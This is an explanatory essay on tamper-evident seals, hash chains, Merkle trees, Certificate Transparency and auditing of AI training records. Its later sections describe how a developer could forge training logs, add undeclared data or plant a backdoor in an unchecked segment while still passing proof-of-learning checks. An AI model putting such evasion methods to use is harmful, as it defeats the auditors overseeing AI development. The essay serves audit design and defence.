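The evidence that these attacks would fool an inspector varies in quality. For 7 per cent of them, the team ran blind or double-blind tests with people who used or inspected the seals. For another 7 per cent, such people examined attacked seals in less formal tests and failed to spot the tampering. For 52 per cent, a demonstration or briefing persuaded them that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team relied on its own judgement because it had no user or application to test against.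 The claim that the team defeated every seal therefore depends a good deal on its own opinion, although it had more experience of the subject than almost anyone.

Factories make modern seals in large numbers, so an attacker can buy spares to practise on and sometimes to use as replacements, whereas a paper lock cut from the letter's own sheet has no spare. But Johnston's team found its attacks on seals quickly, which is a reason to distrust any lock that has been examined only by people who favour it.

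### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston traces these failures to a flaw that conventional seals share. They have to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, and in the meantime the intruder can hide or erase the evidence or replace the whole seal. His alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, starts out holding a secret that shows no one has opened the container, and erases the secret if it detects an opening. To hide the intrusion, the intruder would then have to restore information that no longer exists, rather than repair damage.

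Johnston and Warner (2006) describe four prototype seals in *Anti-Evidence Seals*. One, the Time Trap, has a light sensor and a small processor and sits inside a dark container. When the user presses the start button, the seal picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535. Every minute it combines the key with the time to compute a two-letter code, which it doesn't display. When light enters the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.

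Suppose an intruder opens the container at two o'clock and the inspector opens it at six. The inspector finds the display stuck at two and knows that someone has already opened the container. The intruder could leave a counterfeit that shows six o'clock when the inspector arrives, but it would also have to show the right code for that time. The inspector, or someone at headquarters with a copy of the key, computes the correct code and compares it with the display. The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a guess has a 0.59 per cent chance of being right.

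A two-letter code can work here because the intruder gets only one guess. It would be far too short to seal a computer file, where a forger could try version after version until one matched. Unlike a torn strip, the Time Trap also records when it was opened. And because the supervisors don't have to tell the inspector the correct code in advance, they can find out whether he looked. With a conventional seal, an inspector can report that everything was in order without checking.

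The parts for a Time Trap cost $8 in 2006, and a simpler model with five lights and five buttons cost $5, though its secret had only 25 possible values. With these seals, a dying battery looks the same as tampering, and a seal can react only to what its sensors detect. Someone has to keep the secret safe between installation and inspection. The inventors say anti-evidence seals offer much better security, but they do not report putting the seals through the same kind of trial as the 244 conventional designs.

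### What the inspector has to know

Even experts can miss the signs of tampering. In March 2006 Sonia Trujillo, a member of Johnston's team, tested this at a conference on security seals. According to Anderson, she tampered with nine out of thirty food and drug products using simple methods, then asked 71 tamper-detection experts to examine ten products each and pick the three she had tampered with. The experts did no better than chance. They were supposed to spend only four seconds on each product, but most took significantly longer and it did not help.

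Johnston recommends training inspectors. They should know how attackers defeat the particular seal in use, handle many examples of attacked seals, and look for the most likely forms of attack. This can make a real difference, because 60 per cent of the team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people installed or inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. But Johnston and colleagues found that many users were unwilling or unable to spend the time and money.

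The inspector also has to want to find the damage. Anderson gives the example of a shop assistant who receives a banknote that feels slightly wrong. Looking closely would mean either reporting it or knowingly passing on a forgery, so it is easier not to look. A king who suspected spies would have looked more closely, but a secretary who opened his post might not have.

Even obvious damage may not prove tampering, because seals also break by accident. Anderson notes that the seals on truck speed limiters often break when someone steam-cleans the engine, so the police will not prosecute a driver for a broken seal alone, and drivers know this. A spy who tears open an envelope and cannot restore it can exploit the same doubt by closing it with a sticker that reads "Burst in transit".

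## How hash chains and append-only logs reveal a change

Someone would have had to compare the letter Mary sent with the one Babington received to expose the postscript that Phelippes added. A hash allows this comparison without a second copy of the letter. A log extends the check to thousands of records and their order.

### What the hash function must guarantee

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 32 bytes. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. The protection comes from the difficulty of finding them. Garfinkel (2020), in *The Tricky Cryptographic Hash Function*, separates three requirements:

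- *Preimage resistance*: given a hash, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash.

The kind of resistance a hash function needs depends on who is cheating. An intruder who wants to alter an old evaluation record without changing its hash must find a second preimage, which is a different record with the same hash. The developer that writes the record could instead draft two versions, one with a good result and one with a bad one, and vary harmless details such as spacing in both until it found a pair with the same hash, called a collision. It could then publish that hash and later produce whichever version suited it. Preventing this requires collision resistance. By trial and error,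 finding a second preimage for SHA-256 would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and finding a collision would take about 2¹²⁸, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸.

Researchers have known since 2004 how to produce two files with the same hash under an older function, MD5, yet Garfinkel knew of no public method for finding a file that matches a given MD5 hash. Haber and Stornetta saw why time-stamping needs the stronger property, that it is hard to find any two files with the same hash. People who sign documents have reason to follow the rules because they want their signatures to hold, but a dishonest user of a time-stamping service may gain by breaking them, for example by choosing a hash function for which collisions are easy to find. An auditor should therefore specify the hash function herself rather than accept the developer's choice.

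### A chain of four evaluation records

Suppose a developer tests how often successive versions of a model refuse harmless questions, so that a lower rate is better. It has four records, r₁ to r₄. The chain begins with an agreed value h₀, such as 32 zero bytes, and each later hash follows the rule

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

where H is the hash function and || means that the second string follows directly after the first. The hash h₁ covers record 1. The hash h₂ covers h₁ and record 2, and therefore record 1 as well. By the end, h₄ depends on every bit of all four records and on their order. It is the log head.

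Some months later, someone changes the 61% in record 2 to 16%. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Refusal rate | Hash stored in the log | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 9b2e | 9b2e |
| 2 | 61%, changed to 16% | 40d7 | c815 |
| 3 | 38% | e6a1 | 17f3 |
| 4 | 22% | 5c09 | b24a |

The first hash still matches because it doesn't depend on record 2. The other three don't match, even though records 3 and 4 are unchanged, because each hash is computed partly from the one before it. To find the altered record, the auditor can test each link separately, using the stored value of the previous hash. Only the second link fails. 9b2e and "16%" give c815 instead of 40d7, whereas 40d7 and record 3 still give e6a1.

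The same test exposes a deletion from the middle. If someone removes record 2, record 3 is hashed with 9b2e, and the result is no longer e6a1. A deletion from the end is harder to detect, because the first three records and their hashes still form a valid chain. Only someone who knows there was a fourth record will notice that it is missing.

### A forger who recomputes the chain

The forger in this example left the old hashes in place. A more careful forger would replace 40d7, e6a1 and 5c09 with c815, 17f3 and b24a, and every link would then pass. The new values are the correct hashes of the false records, so the forger would not need to break the hash function. On Garfinkel's 2018 desktop computer, SHA-256 processed a gibibyte in 2.18 seconds, so rebuilding a log of a million one-kilobyte records would take seconds.

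*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of the actions that AI agents take on a person's own computer. Someone with full administrative access could stop the logging software, edit the stored records and rebuild the hashes. The paper excludes this attack from the system's guarantees.

The forger cannot change a copy of 5c09 that someone else holds. An auditor who wrote it down before the change can recompute the chain, get b24a instead, and know that at least one of the four records is different. An earlier head, h₂ or h₃, would also have exposed the change, but h₁ would not, because it covers only the first record. A saved head can reveal changes only to records up to that point. The auditor doesn't need to keep a copy of the records in the meantime, only to store the short head safely.

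### Hashes in the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta wanted a time-stamping service that its customers would not have to trust, so they had the customers keep the old hashes. A customer sends the service the hash of her document and receives a signed certificate containing a serial number, the time, her identity, her hash and details of the previous certificate. Once the next request arrives, the service tells her who made it. Anyone who later doubts her certificate can ask the next customer for the following certificate, which includes her hash, and then go on to the customer after that.

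The service cannot easily back-date a document under this scheme, because it would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other people already hold. It cannot post-date one either, because the certificate must include details of requests that have not yet arrived. Haber and Stornetta thought the only possible fraud was a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme. The scheme also relies on strangers to keep their certificates and answer questions about them.

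Printing a hash in a newspaper solves much of this problem. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing one daily as an advertisement, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm. Surety, Haber and Stornetta's company, prints one weekly in a small classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*. In the interview *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber explains that Surety groups its customers' requests into blocks, reduces each block to a single hash and links these hashes together. NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* reports him as saying that every bit of the printed number depends on every request since 1995. To alter an old request unnoticed, a forger would have to replace the notice printed the following Sunday, and every later one, in libraries around the world.

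Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* adds that customers can check a document against the printed value without the company's help. The lawyer who writes the blog Letters Blogatory came across the newspaper notice in 2018 and worked out why it was in print. An attacker could give someone a false file and then hack Surety's website to display a matching false hash. The newspaper reveals the fraud only to a reader who goes to the library instead of relying on the website.

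A printed hash shows that a document existed by that Sunday, but the document may have been years old by then. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a time-stamp as evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

The week between notices is another weak point, because a dishonest service could still rewrite anything it had received since the last notice. Haber and Stornetta suggest that such a delay often does little harm. They imagine a company that hashes all its documents on the day it creates them. A few later turn out to be incriminating, but the company learns which ones too late to change them undetected. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable".

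Evaluation results often lack this protection. The developer can see that 61% is an unwelcome score as soon as the test ends, and it can alter the record before publishing the next head. Publishing the head weekly would suit routine training records better than test scores. For test scores, the developer should send a head covering the result to an outside party before anyone reads the result.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

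A hash chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check only one record. To confirm that record 2 leads to the head 5c09, she needs every record after it, and a real log may contain millions. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the job by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four records:

1. Hash each record separately: a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃) and d = H(r₄).
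2. Hash the results in pairs: ab = H(a || b) and cd = H(c || d).
3. Hash the two pairs together: root = H(ab || cd).

The root is now the log head. Changing record 2 from 61% to 16% changes b, ab and the root, while a, c, d and cd stay as they were.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular record belongs to the tree. Suppose the auditor has the root, and the developer wants to prove that record 2 is in the log. The developer gives her the record, together with a and cd, and tells her which side each hash goes on. She hashes the record to get b, hashes a with b to get ab, and hashes ab with cd. If the result equals the root, record 2 is in the tree. Bayer and colleagues compare the tree to a tournament in which each player can prove they took part by remembering a short list of opponents on the way to the final.

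The auditor learns nothing about the other three records except two hashes. This suits a developer that is willing to show her one result but not its whole log.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million entries fit in a tree with 20 levels of pairing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events and got proofs of 3 KB. The hashes would take up less than 1 KB at 32 bytes each, so the 3 KB presumably includes the event itself and other data. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove the same thing.

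A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four records, and the log now has six. The two new records have hashes e and f, which combine into ef, and the new root is H(old root || ef). The developer gives her ef. She hashes her saved root with ef and compares the result with the new root. If someone has altered record 2 since she saved the old root, the hash of the left half of the new tree no longer matches it, and the developer would have to find a hash collision to make the comparison succeed.

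Other sizes need a few more hashes. If the auditor's old root covered only three records, it was H(ab || c). To connect it with the four-record tree, the developer supplies ab, c and d. The auditor rebuilds the old root from ab and c, rebuilds the new root from all three, and checks both.

Crosby and Wallach require both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. An inclusion proof alone shows only that a record is in some tree, and a dishonest keeper could build a new tree for each query. Once a consistency proof has shown that the log under a new head extends the log under the old one, the auditor can discard the old head. They also insist that a log is tamper-evident only if someone demands these proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it undetected. A keeper who maintains separate logs for two audiences can pass every check until the auditors compare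 heads.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of such logs protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain name. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate for the bank's name to someone else, who can then impersonate the bank. Ayer (2021) recalls in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that such certificates used to go unnoticed in most cases.

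Certificate Transparency, whose original specification dates from June 2013, makes them visible:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to include the certificate.
3. The authority attaches the receipts. Browsers that enforce the system, such as Chrome, reject a certificate without enough of them.
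4. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and periodically signs a tree head, which gives the number of entries and the root.
5. Independent monitors download the entries and recompute the roots. They also look for certificates that a domain's owner never requested.

A log makes it hard to issue a false certificate secretly, though it does not stop anyone from issuing one. According to Ayer, browsers have stopped trusting several authorities as a result. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log a nearly final version of each certificate before issuing it. Previously, the policy only recommended logging within 24 hours.

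The system has grown very large. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial service, counts 127.4 billion log entries for 30.1 billion certificates across 84 active logs and 115 that no longer accept entries. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, notes that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013.

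This growth made the original design impractical. Let's Encrypt kept its logs in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes, each covering six months, and paid nearly seven figures a year for cloud computing. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. The newer design, Static CT, stores the tree in fixed files of 256 elements each, which ordinary file storage can serve cheaply and which are easy to copy elsewhere. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs at the end of February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only Static CT logs.

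Static CT also changes when a log issues its receipt. Older logs issued it immediately and then had a set period, usually 24 hours, to add the certificate. Several missed the deadline, and some never added certain certificates. A new log issues the receipt only after the entry is in the tree, so the certificate authority has to wait briefly. A log of AI evaluations should do the same, because a receipt for an entry that never appears is worse than no receipt.

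The next step is to make the log part of the certificate. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, which let an authority sign one tree head for potentially millions of certificates. The browser receives a short inclusion proof instead of the usual series of signatures. The main aim is to send less data, because signatures that withstand quantum computers are much longer than present ones. Google and Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, are testing the design on real traffic. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announces an authority that will issue these certificates at scale. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them to be in production by roughly the end of 2027.

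An authority cannot leave one of these certificates out of the log, because a certificate outside the tree does not work. The present system comes close, since browsers reject certificates without receipts. AI evaluations have no equivalent of the browser, so a developer can announce a test score that it never logged, and customers can still read it. The success of Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that append-only logs work at a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that AI developers would log everything.

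### Logs that erase their old keys

A saved head does nothing for entries that arrived after it, which leaves an opening for an intruder who takes over the logging computer. In the late 1990s two pairs of cryptographers, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, developed a way to protect these entries too. It is known as forward-secure logging. In a simplified version, it works as follows:

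1. Before logging begins, the computer and a trusted verifier elsewhere share a secret key, k₁.
2. When record 1 arrives, the computer uses k₁ to compute a tag, which is a kind of hash that nobody can produce without the key. It stores the tag with the record.
3. The computer calculates the next key, k₂ = H(k₁), and erases k₁.
4. It treats each later record in the same way. After four records, only k₅ remains.

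An intruder who breaks in at this point finds k₅. To change record 2 to 16%, he would need k₂ to compute a valid tag for the new version. Getting k₂ from k₅ would mean reversing the hash function three times, which preimage resistance makes infeasible. The verifier still has k₁ and can derive all the later keys from it to check the tags. According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), entries from before the break-in become impossible to alter undetectably, even on an untrusted machine.

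The intruder can still write whatever he likes from record 5 onwards. He can also delete the last few records, which the verifier will notice only if she knows how many records to expect. The log erases a key after every entry, unlike the Time Trap, which has to detect an opening before it erases its key.

Crosby and Wallach note that this approach assumes an honest log keeper who later loses control of the machine. They assume instead that the keeper may be dishonest from the start, which fits the auditor's position better. A developer that runs its own log can keep a copy of k₁ and rewrite every record and tag, and an outsider cannot confirm that it erased the key. Forward security helps against hackers or a resentful employee, but it does little against the developer itself. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges a similar limit in NovaFabric, which seals records of what AI agents have done.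 Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

### A mismatch compared with a torn strip

Checking a hash requires no skill at judging damage. The experts who examined Trujillo's tampered food and drug packages did no better than chance, but any computer that compares two hashes correctly will get the same answer every time.

The check can also reveal a single wrong bit. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitoring program computed the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in a certificate log called Yeti 2022 and found that it differed from the root the log had signed. He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn and found that the log had built its tree with one bit wrong, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log without finding a certificate that produced the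 faulty hash or signing a second, contradictory head for the same number of entries, so it made the log read-only. Websites were unaffected because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

False alarms are likely because saving a record again with different spacing changes its hash as thoroughly as changing the result does. Garfinkel gives an example from criminal investigations, where examiners use hashes to show that their copy of a suspect's disk is faithful. Modern solid-state drives may keep clearing deleted data after an examiner has copied them, so a second copy can have a different hash even though nobody has tampered with the drive.

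A mismatch doesn't show whether a change was deliberate. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and attributes one to a security compromise. In four of the failures, a log signed an inconsistent head, which a dishonest keeper could also have done, but operators' mistakes caused at least three of these. One operator had reused the log's key for a test, and another had botched a recovery. An auditor who finds a mismatch can be certain that the data differ, but she still has to ask why, much as the recipient of a torn packet has to ask whether a spy or a rough journey was responsible.

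A locked letter had one advantage over a hash, because a torn paper strip stays torn, while a hash mismatch disappears once the original data is restored. A developer could change 61% to 16%, show the file to an investor who doesn't check hashes, and then change it back. An auditor who checks the file later will find that it matches the hash. She can use the hash to verify her own copy as it is now, but not to find out whether it was changed earlier or whether other copies were altered.

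The altered copy also looks undamaged, and the saved head does not contain the original figure. The auditor could recover the figure here if she knew that someone had changed only a whole-number percentage in record 2, by trying the 101 possible values until the chain led back to 5c09. If someone had rewritten a long transcript, she would need a surviving copy of the original.

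## Sealing the record of a training run and its weights

A lost original cannot be recovered from its hash, so an auditor depends on what the developer recorded and kept. A training run can last months, and ideally its record would let someone else repeat any part of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls such a record a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and a series of weight snapshots. Ojewale and colleagues also want to record people's decisions, because an investigator may otherwise find out what changed but not who allowed it. A full record would contain roughly the following.

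| Item | What the developer records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hash of the exact version of the training program | Whether the developer ran the program it described |
| Data | Source, licence, filtering, order and hash of each dataset | Whether the model trained on forbidden material or on test questions |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes, random seed | Whether someone could repeat the run |
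| Hardware and software | Type of chip, versions of the software | Whether a small difference in a rerun has an innocent cause |
| Weight snapshots | Hash of the weights and optimizer state at regular intervals | Whether each stage of the run leads to the next |
| Interruptions | Time of each stop, and the snapshot from which training resumed | Whether a gap could hide undeclared training |
| Approvals and waivers | Who decided, why and on what conditions | Who was responsible |

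The optimizer state is easy to forget. It usually consists of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight, so a run that resumes without them updates the weights differently. Interruptions need an entry because when machines fail, the developer goes back to the last snapshot and discards the later steps. An auditor who doesn't know about the interruption will find a gap of several hours or two versions of the same steps. Ojewale and colleagues' examples of training events don't include a crash or restart, although their general-purpose logger could record one.

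### One run through an audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that their design works. Suppose a developer uses the library while fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) to make it refuse fewer harmless questions.

1. The developer registers the dataset. The entry gives its name, version, origin, number of rows and a summary of how the developer prepared it, with an optional hash of the contents.
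2. A manager approves the dataset through a command-line tool, which asks for the manager's name, the reasons, what the approval covers and any conditions.
3. The developer attaches the library to its training script. When fine-tuning starts, the library writes an entry with the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and random seed.
4. The library adds an entry at the end of each pass, after each evaluation and whenever the script saves a snapshot. These entries include the latest measurements, such as accuracy or loss (the measure of error that training reduces).
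5. When the run is over, someone approves the release, or records a waiver if the model has missed a normal requirement. A waiver can be limited to a certain period or group of users.

Each entry is a line of text in a single file and contains its own SHA-256 hash and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has the word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier hash. A verifier program recomputes the chain and reports whether it is intact, how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. The auditor can then filter the entries by model or date, for example to check whether the approval came before the release.

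This check would also reveal a truncated log, as Ojewale and colleagues say, but only if the auditor has a log head from elsewhere. The chain protects only the text of the entries. If a snapshot's entry gives the name "refusal-v3" but no hash of the weights, the developer can replace the weights without changing the log. So an auditor should insist on a hash of every snapshot and on the data hash, which the library treats as optional.

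### A record for every training example

A log entry that covers a whole dataset cannot show what happened to a single example, such as one patient's brain scan. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that tracks each example separately. It logs when the training program used the example and whether it was used for training or testing. At selected snapshots, it also estimates how strongly the example pushed the model towards particular predictions.

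FG-Trac collects these entries in batches, builds a Merkle tree from each batch, and publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. A patient with permission can request the entries about her scan, with short inclusion proofs. The single chain that Ojewale and colleagues use doesn't allow proofs this short.

Logging in this much detail slows some training runs far more than others. On a small image classifier trained on 60,000 pictures, FG-Trac increased the time for one pass through the data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. On a more complex model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and personal data, a pass took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, partly because FG-Trac had to store extra information for its estimates of influence. The image classifier's log reached 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or about 200 bytes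 per picture per pass. At that rate, a single pass through ten billion documents would produce about two terabytes of logs, which a large developer could plausibly store.

Chen and colleagues assume the logging runs as designed and do not address operators who bypass or suppress it before the root goes onto the blockchain. The extra detail therefore does not make a dishonest developer's log more reliable.

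### Signing the weights

The entry for a snapshot needs a hash of the weights themselves, which is quick to compute. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and hashing it would take less than five minutes at the speed Garfinkel measured for SHA-256 on his 2018 desktop computer.

A digital signature guards against an intruder who replaces both the weights and the published hash, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Someone who downloads the model checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A match shows that the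 files are the ones the signer approved, but not how the signer made them.

Matching files are easy to interpret, but a mismatch can have several causes. Suppose someone flips the last bit of one 16-bit weight. The weight changes by less than one per cent, and a model with billions of other weights will almost certainly give the same answers. Flipping a bit in the part of the same weight that sets its scale could make it enormous and ruin the model. The hash changes completely in both cases, so the auditor cannot use it to judge the damage.

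Legitimate conversions also cause mismatches. Developers often convert weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that a model needs less memory and costs less to run, and this changes almost every byte of the file. Even splitting the same weights across a different number of files changes the hashes.

A developer can prevent much of this confusion by logging each conversion, with the hashes of the weights before and after and the exact version and settings of the conversion program. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor can repeat the conversion and expect an exact match. She should still treat the converted model as a new version for testing, because rounding billions of weights can change its behaviour. A mismatch that no log entry explains is suspicious, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

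### An intact record of training that never took place

A developer could write a complete log for a training run that never happened. It could invent the settings and loss figures, chain the entries correctly, sign everything and publish the log head. Every check described so far would succeed, because these checks establish only that the record is unchanged, not that the training took place.

Invented figures in a training log can be hard to detect. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Their forger completed between 50 and 90 per cent of the training steps, then filled the rest of the log with copies of its last genuine measurements plus a little random noise. When three statistical detectors each compared the measurements from a random forged run with those from a random honest one, they rated the forged run as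 more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, while guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A check for exact repetition also failed, because the noise disguised the copying. The study covered only small models and one method of forgery, but a forger who trains a larger model could copy genuine figures in the same way.

Some chips contain a secret key and can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, which engineers call attestation. This can provide better evidence than the developer's own signature, because the developer should not be able to extract the chip's key. Atlas, a framework that researchers at Intel Labs proposed in 2025, combines such hardware with public logs to record how a model passes from training to deployment. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes log entries containing a fixed number of hashes, one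 of which can cover an attestation.

The developer has the chip, though, and Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine its protections. He expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector could find, especially if the chip came in tamper-evident packaging. But Johnston's team defeated all 244 seals it studied, so skilled attackers should try to defeat this packaging before auditors rely on it.

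### Recomputing a few segments

An auditor could instead repeat the training herself, but Shavit considers repeating all of it unworkable because it would cost as much as the original run, the developer would not want to hand over its data and weights, and the result would not match exactly. A developer might also construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

He therefore builds on *proof of learning*, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers show that they had trained a particular model. The auditor recomputes only a few short segments of the run. With improvements from later work, the procedure is roughly this:

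1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the code, settings and data.
2. During training, it saves the weights and optimizer state at regular intervals and publishes hashes of these snapshots.
3. After the run, the auditor chooses some segments at random. The developer must not be able to predict her choices before it has committed to the snapshots.
4. For each segment, the developer supplies the snapshots at both ends and the data the model saw between them. The auditor checks these against the published hashes.
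5. She loads the first snapshot, trains on the data and compares her result with the second snapshot.

The hashes prevent the developer from inventing suitable snapshots after it learns which segments the auditor has chosen. Shavit suggests protecting trade secrets by doing the recomputation on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

If a share *s* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance that she misses every false one is at most

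(1 − s)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 10 segments per run.

| Share of the run that was fabricated | Most that should escape, by the formula | Share that escaped in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

She would need to check 29 segments to catch at least 95 per cent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are false. The method is much less likely to catch a single false segment, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. With 10 checks, the chance of picking that segment was 1.5 to 12 per cent, depending on the length of the run.

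The auditor should also check that each segment begins with the snapshot that ended the previous one and that the last snapshot is the released model. Otherwise the developer could show her honest segments from one run and release a model from another. She needs only the hashes for this check, but Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their protocol.

Storage is another problem, since a single snapshot of a large model can take terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the auditor choose segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the others. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but if the auditor has promised exactly 10 checks and has already used them, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. To prevent this, they suggest giving each segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer never knows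 whether the checks are over.

### Honest reruns that do not match

In step 5, the auditor cannot simply hash her result and look for a match, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Training involves a huge number of these sums, and different chips may do them in different orders. The small differences then build up from one training step to the next.

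The auditor therefore has to accept results that are close enough. Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between her result and the developer's snapshot by the distance the weights moved during her rerun. An exact match gives a ratio of 0. If the developer did no training and submitted the same snapshot for both ends of the segment, the ratio is 1. To set the limit, they rerun segments of their own honest run and add a margin to the largest error.

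For one type of image classifier, the limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the chips' results varied so much. In one test, a forger computed the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps and skipped the rest. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65. Too strict a limit rejects honest work, and about 3 per cent of honest runs of this type failed the recomputation.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error at a given step. The team ran the same honest training on different chips, measured how far the gradients diverged and used the results to set the limit on acceptable divergence. With fixed training settings, their method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results. When they reused a limit with other datasets, settings or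 chips, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055 per cent and was 1.1 per cent in the worst case. An auditor who checks hundreds of segments should still expect an occasional false alarm and needs a way to investigate it before accusing anyone.

### Detecting false training data

Recomputing a segment takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which segments to check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that a language model does slightly better than expected on text it has just seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says that the model saw certain documents just before a snapshot, the auditor can test the snapshot for this advantage.

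They tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a snapshot every 1,000. Checking 1 per cent of the data in each segment and running their other new tests would take 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. Recomputing even one of the 18 segments would add more than 5 per cent.

The results depended on the kind of deception:

- When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped abruptly at the join. The later snapshots also showed no trace of the text from before it.
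- When they disguised the jump with artificial snapshots halfway between the two runs, those snapshots lacked the expected advantage on recent text.
- When they skipped some of the declared data, the test could tell honest segments from segments with as little as 5 per cent missing.
- When they added undeclared data, the test found nothing, because an auditor cannot test for documents she doesn't know about. Recomputing the affected segment did reveal the addition, even when it was only 5 per cent of computer code.

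The last result is a serious limitation, since a developer that breaks a rule about training data will usually want to hide what it used. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, which shows the auditor where to recompute, but the developer can prevent this by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. Choi and colleagues say that their methods would also miss modest additions to a few segments and small changes to the weights that plant a backdoor. The methods don't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use a great deal, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts and the developer cannot commit to that data in advance.

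### How forgers have passed the checks

Proof of learning turned out to be less secure than its inventors hoped. Within about a year, other researchers showed how to build false transcripts that passed the original check and took less computation than honest training. The check left some choices open, so a forger could pick starting weights already close to the final model, or prepare the data so that it moved the weights in the desired direction. The check also allowed for honest differences between runs, so a forged transcript did not have to match exactly.

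Choi and colleagues remove some of these choices by hashing the whole dataset, combining the hash with a short number that the developer chooses, and using the result to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes both. The developer can't adjust the data to suit a particular stage of training, because it has to fix all the data before it knows the weights at that stage.

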